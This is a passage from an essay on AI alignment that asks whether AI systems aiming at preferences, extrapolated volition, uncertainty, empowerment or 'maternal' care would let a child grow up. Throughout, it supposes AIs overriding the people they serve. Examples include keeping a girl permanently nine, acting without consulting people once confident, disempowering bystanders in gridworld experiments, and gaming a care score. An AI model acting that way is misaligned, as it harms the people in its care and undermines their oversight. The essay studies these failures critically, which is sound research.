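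People can also approve of a change that conflicts with their present values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. Giang still wishes he cared a little more about frivolity, and he expects that he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail. An AI that followed his present tastes might keep him away from her, while one that asked how he would like his tastes to change would send him to see her. Asking is better, but a nine-year-old may not have thought about the question, and a baby can't think about it at all.

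### Being glad afterwards

Most adults are glad they grew up, but a girl whom an AI had kept at nine might be just as glad that she hadn't. Sotala's appeal to a grateful future self has the same problem. If an AI judges by later approval, letting her grow up and keeping her at nine both meet that standard, and it can choose between them on other grounds, such as which takes fewer resources.

Another of Pettigrew's examples shows why being glad afterwards can be a poor reason to act. Deborah has decided to have a baby, but she has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and won't wish for a different one. So she can correctly predict that she will be glad, but most people would still tell her to wait. An AI could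 predict just as well that a girl kept at nine would be glad, and it would still have no good reason to keep her at that age.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason for caution, taken from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. People's preferences adapt to what is available to them, including when their surroundings are oppressive or addictive. For example, a girl who can't grow up might stop wanting to, since she would be better off without the wish.

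Later regret seems more informative than later approval. When someone recovers from an addiction and wishes it had never happened, she is criticising the history that made her who she is, which people don't do lightly. But even regret can mislead. In an example of Pettigrew's, Cheragh has an idea for a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise her standards above what the novel achieves. She would regret her choice whether or not she wrote it, so an AI that tried to spare her regret could not recommend either option.

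### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment and human values, thinks we should judge a change by how it came about. She imagines three people who start with no special interest in jazz and end up loving it. Daniel once fell asleep at a concert, but he suspects that his friend hears something he is missing, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. A recommender system keeps suggesting jazz videos to Finley, who watches one after another and is obsessed within weeks.

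All three come to love jazz, so the new taste can't explain what is wrong in Elsa's case. Ammann points to how far each person determined the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult worked to make sure Elsa couldn't. Finley, who never went looking for jazz, is somewhere in between. The company's commercial interests probably shaped what it recommended, and recommendation systems can encourage compulsive use.

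This account handles religious conversion well, because it distinguishes an atheist who reads her way to belief from one who joins a cult. It also explains what is wrong with addiction, which weakens a person's ability to stop. But it works less well for adolescence. A girl doesn't choose puberty, and she can't stop it at thirteen if she dislikes the person she is becoming. A widow doesn't choose to grieve, either. If the AI prevented every change people hadn't chosen, it would prevent both puberty and grief.

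Ammann offers her account as a starting point, and names parenting and education among the cases she would like to test it on. One reader objected that some good changes leave no room for turning back, like crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway. The reader suggested that such a change might be acceptable if the person's wiser, better-informed self would endorse it. Ammann found this appealing, but she doubted that everyone has a single wiser self, or that we could find out what it would accept. She preferred a test that would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. Adolescence looks very like crossing the bridge, so an AI that applied her test strictly to children would be too cautious about letting them grow up.

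### Preventing change as a harm of its own

Ammann does not want to prevent every change that falls short of her test. She argues that an AI can wrong people both by causing illegitimate changes in their values and by preventing legitimate ones. An AI that never manipulates anyone could still prevent legitimate changes. Suppose George asks an AI assistant to suggest hobbies, and it always picks ones that fit the tastes he already has. It never lies to him or pressures him, and he enjoys every suggestion. But he may never come across a hobby that would have changed what he cares about.

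Ammann answers the objection that George has missed an opportunity but nobody has harmed him. She imagines a society that systematically stops people from pursuing things they might come to value. Most of us would call it authoritarian, even if it never told anyone what to believe, because it exercises arbitrary power over people and takes away their chance to shape their own lives. She then gives three philosophical reasons to protect this freedom. Kant's principle of acting as I would want everyone to act requires me to protect your ability to revise your values if I want to be able to revise mine. People designing a society without knowing their place in it, as in John Rawls's thought experiment, would want everyone to have this freedom. John Stuart Mill observed that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, which is a reason to keep the ability to change our minds.

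Mill's reason seems the hardest for a hedonist to dismiss. People behind Rawls's veil who cared only about happiness might accept permanent childhood if it made everyone happier, but even they would have to consider the risk of a mistake that no adult would be left to correct.

Ammann also describes how an AI could block change without trying to, using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". Once a school measures learning by grades, for example, teachers and pupils pay more attention to what grades capture and less to curiosity or wisdom. They are then also less likely to notice what the grades leave out. An AI would make this worse by pursuing the measure more effectively. A person reading job applications sometimes realises halfway through the pile that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI that sorts the pile by the firm's existing criteria will be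 faster, but the firm will lose that chance to discover its mistake. An AI in charge of a nursery might track sleep, smiles and safety in the same way, and nobody would notice that the children had stopped developing.

If our deepest values never change, the girl will only discover better ways to pursue values she already has, and the AI could work out those values now and act on them without waiting for her to grow up. Ammann doubts that a child already has the values she will hold as an adult. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can keep the peace, depending partly on the people and ideas she meets. If Ammann is right, letting the girl grow up is not enough, because she could become many different adults and an AI that raises her will affect which one she becomes.

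### Wanting to care about something

Ammann's account draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of how someone can rationally set out to value something she doesn't value yet. A review of Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) in *The Philosophical Quarterly* gives the example of Gina, a student wondering whether to take a course in music appreciation. She doesn't care much for classical music, but she has glimpsed something in it and is dissatisfied with her present tastes. She can't say exactly what she hopes to gain, because if she could, she would already value it. Callard calls this kind of reason "proleptic". It rests partly on what Gina cares about now, such as getting a good grade, and partly on what she would care about as the person she is trying to become.

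Other philosophers had treated such a change as the result of one big decision, after which the transformation happens on its own. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, another review of the book, Callard disputes this and describes aspiration as a form of activity. Much of childhood looks like this activity. A girl who clomps about in her mother's shoes or insists on reading a book that is too hard for her has some inkling of what being older is like, and is practising. So an AI could not settle the matter by asking her on her ninth birthday whether she wants to grow up, because her attempts to be older are better evidence than her answer.

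These attempts also depend on other people. DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes Callard's remark that "Aspirants are characteristically needy people", who can see that their own ideas of what is valuable fall short and so need parents, teachers and coaches. An AI could therefore hold a child back by leaving her alone. If it was her only carer and never gave her a hard book or let her fail at anything, she might stay childish even if it never interfered with her body.

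Callard's idea fits the nine-year-old much better than Soares's baby, who isn't aspiring to anything, and it doesn't cover puberty. Ammann's reasons for protecting self-determined change suggest a way to cover both cases. If it matters that people can shape and revise their own values, it also matters that they acquire the ability to do so, and nobody can choose to acquire it before having it. An AI could therefore judge a change by its effect on a person's later ability to form aims and act on them. Adolescence builds that ability, addiction narrows it and dementia destroys it. Grief mostly leaves it intact, as does conversion unless the new community cuts the believer off from everyone else.

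Only this question gives the expected answer in all five cases. I would not put much weight on five cases, though, and harder ones are easy to find. For example, a thoughtful woman might freely decide to join a strict religious order and promise to obey her superiors for life. She would give up much of her ability to revise her aims, but most people think an AI should respect her decision. The question also gives no reason to object if an AI turns a toddler into a capable adult overnight.

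### Choosing on behalf of a changing person

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't foresee, including what they value. In one of her examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they add that you can't understand what it is like until you are one. You can't work out whether you would be better off by trying to imagine it. A nine-year-old can't foresee what growing up will be like either, so an AI can't learn very much from whether she says she wants to. Paul suggests that people may choose such experiences to discover who they will become. This seems to favour growing up, since a girl who stays nine discovers less, but staying nine for seventy years would also be a discovery, because nobody has done it. A girl whom an AI has kept at nine might also be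 as content as the vampires, so her contentment wouldn't settle whether the AI was right to keep her there.

Pettigrew came to the problem through years of deciding whether to adopt a child. He thought becoming a parent might change his values, and didn't know whether to go by his present values or his later ones. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short account of his view, he proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values. The present self decides for the whole group. It must give some weight to future selves because its decision affects them, and to past selves if it benefits from sacrifices they made. He mostly leaves open how much weight each self should get.

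To see what this would mean for the girl, take the ten-year example from earlier and leave out the first year, which goes the same way whatever the AI decides. By her childhood wishes, the other nine years are worth 8.55 points if the AI holds her back and 1.8 if she grows up. By her adult wishes, they are worth 0.9 and 5.4. If *w* is the weight of the child and 1 − *w* the weight of the adult, growing up scores higher when

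1.8*w* + 5.4(1 − *w*) > 8.55*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

which holds if *w* is below 0.4. So the AI lets her grow up only if it gives the adult at least one and a half times as much weight as the child. Pettigrew thinks a person may give more weight to selves whose values are closer to her present ones, which would count against the adult.

There is also a problem about which selves to count. Pettigrew assesses becoming a parent by combining the values of the selves he would have if he became one. If the AI holds the girl back, her adult self never exists, so this method leaves that self out. Holding her back is then worth 8.55 points, while letting her grow up can't be worth more than 5.4, however the selves are weighted. To favour growing up, the AI must therefore count an adult who may never exist. Pettigrew may not need to do this, because he is asking how people should choose for themselves,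 and few people can prevent their later selves from existing, but an AI choosing for a child can't avoid it.

### Two proposals for AI systems

Zhi-Xuan and Kanwal each led work on how an AI should treat people whose preferences really change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first consider an AI that acts on a person's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and had thought harder. This works when her preferences change because she learns something, but it gives no guidance when her informed preferences themselves change, since the new ones may be no better informed than the old ones. The group also doubts that it helps to divide a person into moments and add up what she wants in each, partly because this ignores what makes her one person.

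They conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as the target and instead build AI that meets the standards for its role, as a good doctor or teacher does. They think a good assistant admits that it is unsure what people want and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It also lets people's values change through "normatively acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, volition, or even drift", without manipulating or restricting them. They suggest training AI systems on people's judgements about how an ideal assistant behaves.

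This would probably protect the girl, because nearly anyone who judged the AI's behaviour would object if it kept her at nine. But the phrase "normatively acceptable" doesn't specify which changes an AI should allow in harder cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Ammann, accept that it isn't obvious how to draw the line, and say that society will have to decide on the standards together. The right standards also depend on the AI's role. An assistant that respected a toddler's wishes as it would an adult's might never vaccinate her, so an AI that looks after children needs the standards of a good guardian, which the paper doesn't work out.

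Kanwal and Tran keep the aim of improving a person's well-being but add five limits on how an AI may change her in doing so. These limits conflict in the girl's case.

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. Adolescence brings plenty of such conflict, so this could count against growing up.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much she would object to her life when she looks back from the end of the period. A girl kept at nine might have no objection.
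- Bounded influence limits how far the AI may move her preferences from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to increase factual errors that shape what she wants. It could keep her at nine and still tell her the truth.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the AI to protect her ability to shape her own future, and to do so more strongly the less sure it is of what she wants. This should help her, but a contented child's wishes are easy to read, so the AI might feel sure.

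Bounded influence probably offers her the firmest protection. In words, it requires that

total over time of (distance between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline) ≤ *B*

where *B* is a budget that the designers set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary growth moves her preferences by one unit a year and *B* is 20 over ten years. If the baseline is an ordinary upbringing, keeping her at nine uses 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55 units, so the AI may not do it. But it could hold her back for two years and then let her grow at the normal rate. She would be two years behind her friends for the rest of the decade, at a total of 19 units. If the baseline were instead the preferences she had at nine, the limit would rule out growing up, much as the starting-state baseline did.

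Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the size of the budget, the measure of distance or how to divide preferences into layers. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's current path involves addiction or violence, because the AI may have to change her preferences to protect her agency. An AI that took an ordinary upbringing as its baseline would let the girl grow up. But if she would otherwise become an alcoholic at twenty, keeping her sober would count as influence, and the designers would have to decide in advance whether the AI could exceed its budget to do so.

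## Which goals have been proposed instead, and would they let a child grow up?

If designers limit how far an AI may change people, they still have to decide which changes count. Other researchers have looked for a goal that would settle such questions without anyone having to specify that children should grow up. Three examples are useful for testing these goals. An infant can't tell the AI anything about her future. An eight-year-old says she never wants to grow up. A sixteen-year-old wants to leave home, and her parents disagree about whether she should.

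Most people would want an AI to let the infant and the eight-year-old grow up. They would disagree more about the sixteen-year-old, but few would want an AI either to lock her in or to drive her to the station without asking why she was leaving.

| What the AI aims at | Infant | Eight-year-old | Sixteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people would want if they were wiser | Grows up, if humanity would want that | Probably grows up | Probably decides with her family |
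| What people want, which the AI is unsure of | Depends on whom it asks | Depends on how it reads her remark | Depends on whose wishes it serves |
| People's ability to reach their goals | Grows up, perhaps too fast | Usually grows up | Probably leaves, after some checking |
| Caring as a parent does | Depends on which parts of parenting it copies | The same | Depends on when it lets go |

### What people would want if they had grown up further

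Extrapolated volition, one of the meanings Soares gave to "satisfying preferences", goes back to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is really in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Here an AI can find it by correcting one fact. On harder questions, it would have to work out how years of learning would change Fred's mind.

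Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do this for all of humanity and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would predict what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". He describes the ideal version as giving each person new knowledge and a year to think, then seeing what they believe after growing up for another fifty years. The word "together" matters because people form their values partly through one another, so the AI shouldn't predict who someone would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell.

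The standard therefore includes growing up. The eight-year-old's wish to stay eight counts only as far as she would still hold it as an adult, and few adults would. Unlike an AI that follows her current wishes, an AI that extrapolates them has to consider what she would want as an adult, even if it could stop her from becoming one.

However, this growing up happens only in the AI's predictions. The AI uses the predicted adults to choose what to do with the real child, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that they would choose to let her mature. If a wiser humanity would decide that a much longer childhood was better, the AI would provide one. A defender can reply that this would be the right result. Anyone who agrees with Aristotle will expect wiser people never to choose a much longer childhood, but a hedonist has less reason to expect this.

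The infant is a harder case, which Yudkowsky discusses directly. He writes that the idea that infants are destined to grow into adult humans is found only in genes and parents, not in a six-month-old's mind. If an AI extended an infant's own wishes and made her more capable of pursuing them, she might become a kind of super-infant, with great powers and no interest in adult life. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against giving each person an AI that follows only that person's volition. He would start from the wishes of humanity as a whole, under which a six-year-old might, for example, have to grow to eighteen before deciding what to become next.

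So other people's extrapolated wishes govern the infant. Yudkowsky admits that a future civilisation might condemn him for letting a majority overrule her, but he thinks that turning infants away from becoming human would be "following philosophy off a cliff". He adds that a collective system could later hand decisions to individuals, whereas a system made of separate individual wishes could never change its own rules. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a collective system, but that system would settle Soares's question about the baby using other people's wishes and not her own.

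The answer will be clear only if people agree. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a later forum post, objects that extrapolated volition rests on strong assumptions about convergence and coherence. Yudkowsky had allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent, and in that case he wanted the AI to fail visibly and safely. People seem more likely to agree on whether babies should grow up than on almost anything else, and much less likely to agree on which religion to raise them in or when they should leave home.

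He suggested that where the predictions diverge, the AI should leave people's options open. He also thought it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though by the end of the essay he doubted that such rules belonged in the starting design. He imagined people living in a world with a few rules that everyone could understand, where the AI didn't manage the details of their lives. An AI like that would probably let the sixteen-year-old and her family decide whether she leaves.

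Critics of extrapolated volition also object that good parents let their children acquire values the parents don't share. To them, an AI that works out what the present generation would value, then optimises the world for those values, seems more like a parent who brainwashes a child into an improved version of the family's beliefs. Defenders reply that only the AI's goal is fixed and the children's values can still vary. They add that if people want their children to make up their own minds, the AI's goal will include that wish.

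But parents may give children this freedom because centuries of experience have taught them that copying their own values into children turns out badly, rather than because they value it for its own sake. An AI might be able to avoid those bad results, and then this reason for freedom would no longer apply. Yudkowsky partly answers this objection. He points out that an American of 1800 would be horrified by much of life in 2000, doubts that the past should have a veto over the future, and intends his procedure only as a starting point that humanity could replace. But the procedure still begins with the values of people alive today, so a sixteen-year-old's freedom to reject those values would depend on whether her elders, once wiser, would have wanted her to have it.

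### An AI that isn't sure what people want

Extrapolation requires an AI to predict what people would want after decades of thought. The AI could instead start out uncertain about what they want, and ask them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in 2016, and researchers now call such problems assistance games. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes them as problems in which the AI is uncertain about a person's utility function, which scores outcomes by how much she values them, and learns it by interacting with her.

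An AI that is unsure whether a plan will help people has a reason to ask them first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI thinks its plan for a family has a 90 per cent chance of helping them by 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of harming them by 40. Going ahead is worth 5 points on average. If the parents know which kind of plan it is, asking first is worth 9, because they will approve a good plan and stop a bad one. The AI should also accept correction, because someone who tries to switch it off probably knows something it doesn't.

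The benefit of asking depends on the person's judgement. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and the AI must obey her, asking is worth 9 − 13*e*. This is less than 5, the value of acting without asking, when *e* is above about 31 per cent, so an AI that expected a child to be wrong more often than that would do better to act without consulting her. An AI that became certain of its plan would gain nothing by consulting anybody.

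Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistance game assumes that a true utility function exists and that interaction can reveal it. The infant has no opinion about adult life for the AI to discover. After ten months of close attention, the AI would be as unsure as at the start, and its behaviour would depend on its initial assumptions or on whichever adults it asked.

The eight-year-old has an opinion, and the AI has to judge how much it reveals. Suppose the AI is at first 95 per cent confident that she would be better off growing up, by her own utility function. It assumes that a child has a 20 per cent chance of saying she never wants to grow up if she would be better off doing so, and an 80 per cent chance if she wouldn't. When the girl says it once, the AI's confidence falls to about 83 per cent, which still favours letting her grow up. But if she says it on three nights in a row and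 the AI treats each remark as new evidence, its confidence falls to about 23 per cent.

An AI that understood children would realise that it had probably heard the girl express the same mood three times. But then its knowledge of childhood, rather than its uncertainty, would be protecting her. Caution may not protect her either, because the AI might think it safest to pause her growth while it collected more evidence.

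For the sixteen-year-old, someone has to decide whom the AI is assisting. Suppose her mother wants her to stay, her father thinks she should go, and she has already packed. An AI can recognise that it is unsure what each of them wants and still have no way to weigh their wishes against one another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) mentions research on assistants that serve several people with different aims, but a designer still has to choose how much each person's aims count.

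Developers already train AI systems to learn what people want. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, compares two methods of doing this. One is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI watches somebody and infers the goal she seems to be pursuing. A team at Stanford used it to teach a model helicopter stunts that human pilots had demonstrated. But a child with limited motor skills can't demonstrate much, and an AI that adopted the apparent goals of a compulsive gambler would help him gamble.

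The other method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's preferences and is used for most well-known chatbots. Christian compares the result to the answer a focus group would most approve of. Like the training that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, this method would probably protect both younger children. It might serve the sixteen-year-old less well, because strangers' ideas about family life could outweigh both her wishes and her parents'.

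### Counting what a person could do

A third approach is to have an AI protect people's agency as a separate goal, and assess for itself how its actions would affect that agency instead of asking people what they want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) propose this in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They share the worry that an AI that aims to satisfy people's intentions will simplify them, and they doubt that people would notice, since someone can feel in control without being in control.

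They define agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. In their formula, *f*(*g*) is the value of a goal *g*, including how able the person is to achieve it, and her total agency is

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*gₖ*)

Growing up usually raises a person's score. In an invented example, an eight-year-old has 3 points for make-believe games, 2 for being carried to bed and 1 for reading. As an adult she would have 1 point for make-believe, none for being carried, 4 for reading, and 8 for work and love, so her total would rise from 6 to 13.

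Mitelut and colleagues worry that a simple sum would let big gains in one goal justify the complete loss of another, so they add a weight to any goal whose value falls. But their formula multiplies this weight by the goal's remaining value, so the weight has no effect when that value reaches zero. Designers could still do what the paper intends by counting each lost point several times. Growing up gains the girl 11 points and loses her 4. If each lost point counted as much as three gained ones, the loss would count as 12 points and outweigh the gain, so the AI would keep her eight years old.

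Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by how many different goals she could reach, whatever she actually wants. An AI can apply this measure to an infant without knowing her wishes. With the exponent they suggest, it is

power = log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + …)

where each *C* is her chance of reaching one possible goal, reduced if it would take a long time. The result is in bits. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of 16 goals has 4 bits of power, and someone who can be sure of any one of 1,024 has 10. Squaring the chances favours reliable options, so four goals with a 50 per cent chance each count for no more than one certain goal.

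The AI then combines power across people and over time, giving extra weight to the weakest people and the worst periods. The calculation is simple if there is only one person, she can reach each goal either with certainty or not at all, the future is barely discounted, and the other adjustable settings are 1. Each year then adds a penalty of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of goals she can reach, and the AI tries to keep the total low. Suppose a child can reach 16 goals and an adult 1,024, and the AI compares three plans for the seventy years after the girl's eighth birthday.

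| Plan | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| She never grows up | 70 × 1/16 | 4.38 |
| She grows up at eighteen | 10 × 1/16 + 60 × 1/1,024 | 0.68 |
| She becomes an adult overnight | 70 × 1/1,024 | 0.07 |

The AI lets her grow up, but it would much rather make her an adult tomorrow. It would have this preference with other numbers too, because Heitzig and Potham include an axiom that moving power earlier is always an improvement. An AI with ordinary abilities couldn't do much harm this way, because their model allows for people's limited judgement and the AI avoids offering more options than someone can handle. It would gain little by giving an eight-year-old a bank account and a car. But an AI that could give her an adult's mind overnight would have a strong reason to do so, and the goods of childhood that Gheaus and Brennan describe would count only as far as they gave her power.

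A very helpful AI creates the opposite problem, because the formula counts the goals a person can reach with the AI's assistance. If the AI will build, fetch or arrange anything the girl asks for, she might be able to reach 1,024 goals at eight and the same number at forty, so growing up would bring her no extra power. The possible goals might include some that only an adult can reach, such as bringing up a child, but also some that only a child can.

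Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra assumption that would help here, although they introduce it to reduce people's dependence on the system. The AI would assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against human power. In a simple version, suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of ceasing to work, and that without it the girl can reach 4 goals as a child or 256 as an adult. Her expected penalty is then about 0.0035 for each year as a child and 0.0010 for each year as an adult, so the AI again has a reason to let her grow up and to teach her to manage without it.

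The eight-year-old might also order the AI to keep her as she is. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to ask for confirmation before acting on an order, particularly an irreversible one, in case the person has made a mistake. In one of their examples, someone who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time has to confirm an order once before the AI obeys. By the same formula, someone who makes them 30 per cent of the time has to confirm twice. This catches mistaken orders, but it doesn't stop a girl who firmly wants to stay eight, because she will confirm as often as the AI asks.

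That example assumes an AI that considers only people's current power. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that looks further ahead to withhold the means of self-harm from anyone likely to use them, so it might well refuse her. But it might also be reluctant to help the woman who wanted to join a strict religious order. It could count joining as one of her possible goals, but she would give up many others by joining, and the measure doesn't account for her being old enough to decide.

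Leaving home would probably give the sixteen-year-old more options, and the extra weight on weaker people would favour her over her parents. An AI that worked only for her parents could easily leave her with fewer options. Yang and colleagues built small gridworlds in which an assistant moves boxes to help a simulated user while a simulated bystander pursues its own goals. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, roughly how much the user's actions influence what happens later. In between 27 and 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant.

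These assistants harmed the bystander without aiming to, because they had no reason to keep the bystander's path clear. A family is very different from a grid of boxes, but the same thing could happen if an AI ran a household to give the parents as much freedom as possible. Their daughter might gradually find that her use of the car, the money and the front door depended on somebody else's plans. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, so Yang and colleagues think the right objective could let an assistant help one person with less damage to others.

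The case for these goals is still mostly theoretical. In an earlier paper on the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) wrote that it might be safer than goals based directly on utility. They have since called for independent researchers to look for its flaws. The approach does seem better suited to the infant than asking her what she wants. However, designers would have to correct for its impatience and for a powerful enough assistant's ability to make a child's power equal to an adult's.

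### An AI as a mother

Parents have a goal that usually leads them to let their children grow up, so some people have suggested giving AI a similar one. The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist. In a talk in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called for AI with "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He also thought that most such AI systems wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die.

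Hinton repeated the proposal in Toronto in 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, one of his slides said the AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". He called the idea the best he could do so far.

An AI that wanted people to realise their potential would let all three young people develop. But happiness and potential can conflict, as they did for the girl who was happier at nine, and the slide doesn't give either priority. A baby's control over its mother is also limited, because it works largely through crying. As with Christiano's safeguard, a contented baby would raise no objection to staying small. Human mothers have also never been able to stop a baby from growing, so their instincts are untested in that situation.

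Those instincts may also be too simple to make an AI let children grow up. They probably include finding a baby's cry unpleasant, enjoying the smell of one's own baby and liking the sight of a cute, happy infant. None of these is a wish for the baby to become an independent adult, and an AI that enjoyed cute, happy infants and could do anything it liked would have a reason to keep them that way. Parents seem to learn much of what they do for older children from the people around them, and cultures differ a good deal in how they raise children.

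Someone who favours the proposal could answer that "maternal" should cover everything good parents do until a child is about 25, including things that make her cry now but help her later. This is a much better goal, but developers could no longer find it in the brain as an instinct and copy it. The AI would have to learn what good parents are trying to achieve, since Williamson's mother had the instincts and still kept him in his crib.

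In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik imagines people as the caregivers and intelligent machines as the children, the reverse of Hinton's roles. She points out that people have always had to bring up intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or even reject them. For her, the morality of being a parent lies in taking a creature who can't make its own decisions and turning it into one who can.

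If an AI took care of people in this sense, permanent childhood would be a failure, however happy the child was. The sixteen-year-old's wish to leave would be a sign that the AI was succeeding, even if it thought she should wait a year. Gopnik's practical reason for letting children reject their parents' values is that each generation faces a slightly different world and has to invent new values to suit it. A powerful AI could weaken this reason by keeping the world the same. But the rest of her account doesn't depend on the world changing, since it may be worth bringing up a person who can make her own decisions even if the world stays the same.

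Christian similarly concludes that true care must include helping people "to no longer need care", drawing on two science fiction stories about machines that take care of people. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a machine supplies everyone's needs, and the authorities kill babies who seem likely to grow too strong, reasoning that they would never be happy in the life it offers. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt", an automatic house ties the children's shoes and paints their pictures. When their father removes the painting machine so that his son will learn to paint, the boy says he wants only to look, listen and smell.

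Christian also recognises that carers often have to refuse children things, and lists several possible justifications. A parent may have aims of her own, such as keeping the child alive. She may be acting for the child's future self, for the child's higher aims rather than passing ones, or for an objective idea of the child's good. He doesn't choose among these, but in the eight-year-old's case they would usually support the same decision.

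Helping people stop needing care is the most promising of these aims in all three cases. It would lead an AI to feed the infant while she learned to feed herself, to let the eight-year-old say whatever she liked about growing up while trusting her with a little more each year, and to make sure the sixteen-year-old could cook and manage money before she left. It wouldn't fit everyone, because some people will always need help, and Christian notes that care near the end of life can't have quite this purpose.

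Turning this aim into a score would bring back specification failure. An AI that earned points for every task a child did without help could stop helping her. Christian describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, then found that she was forcing him to drink water so she could earn more. Gans could see what had gone wrong because the payments were only a means of raising his children, but an AI whose whole goal was the score would have no reason to object.
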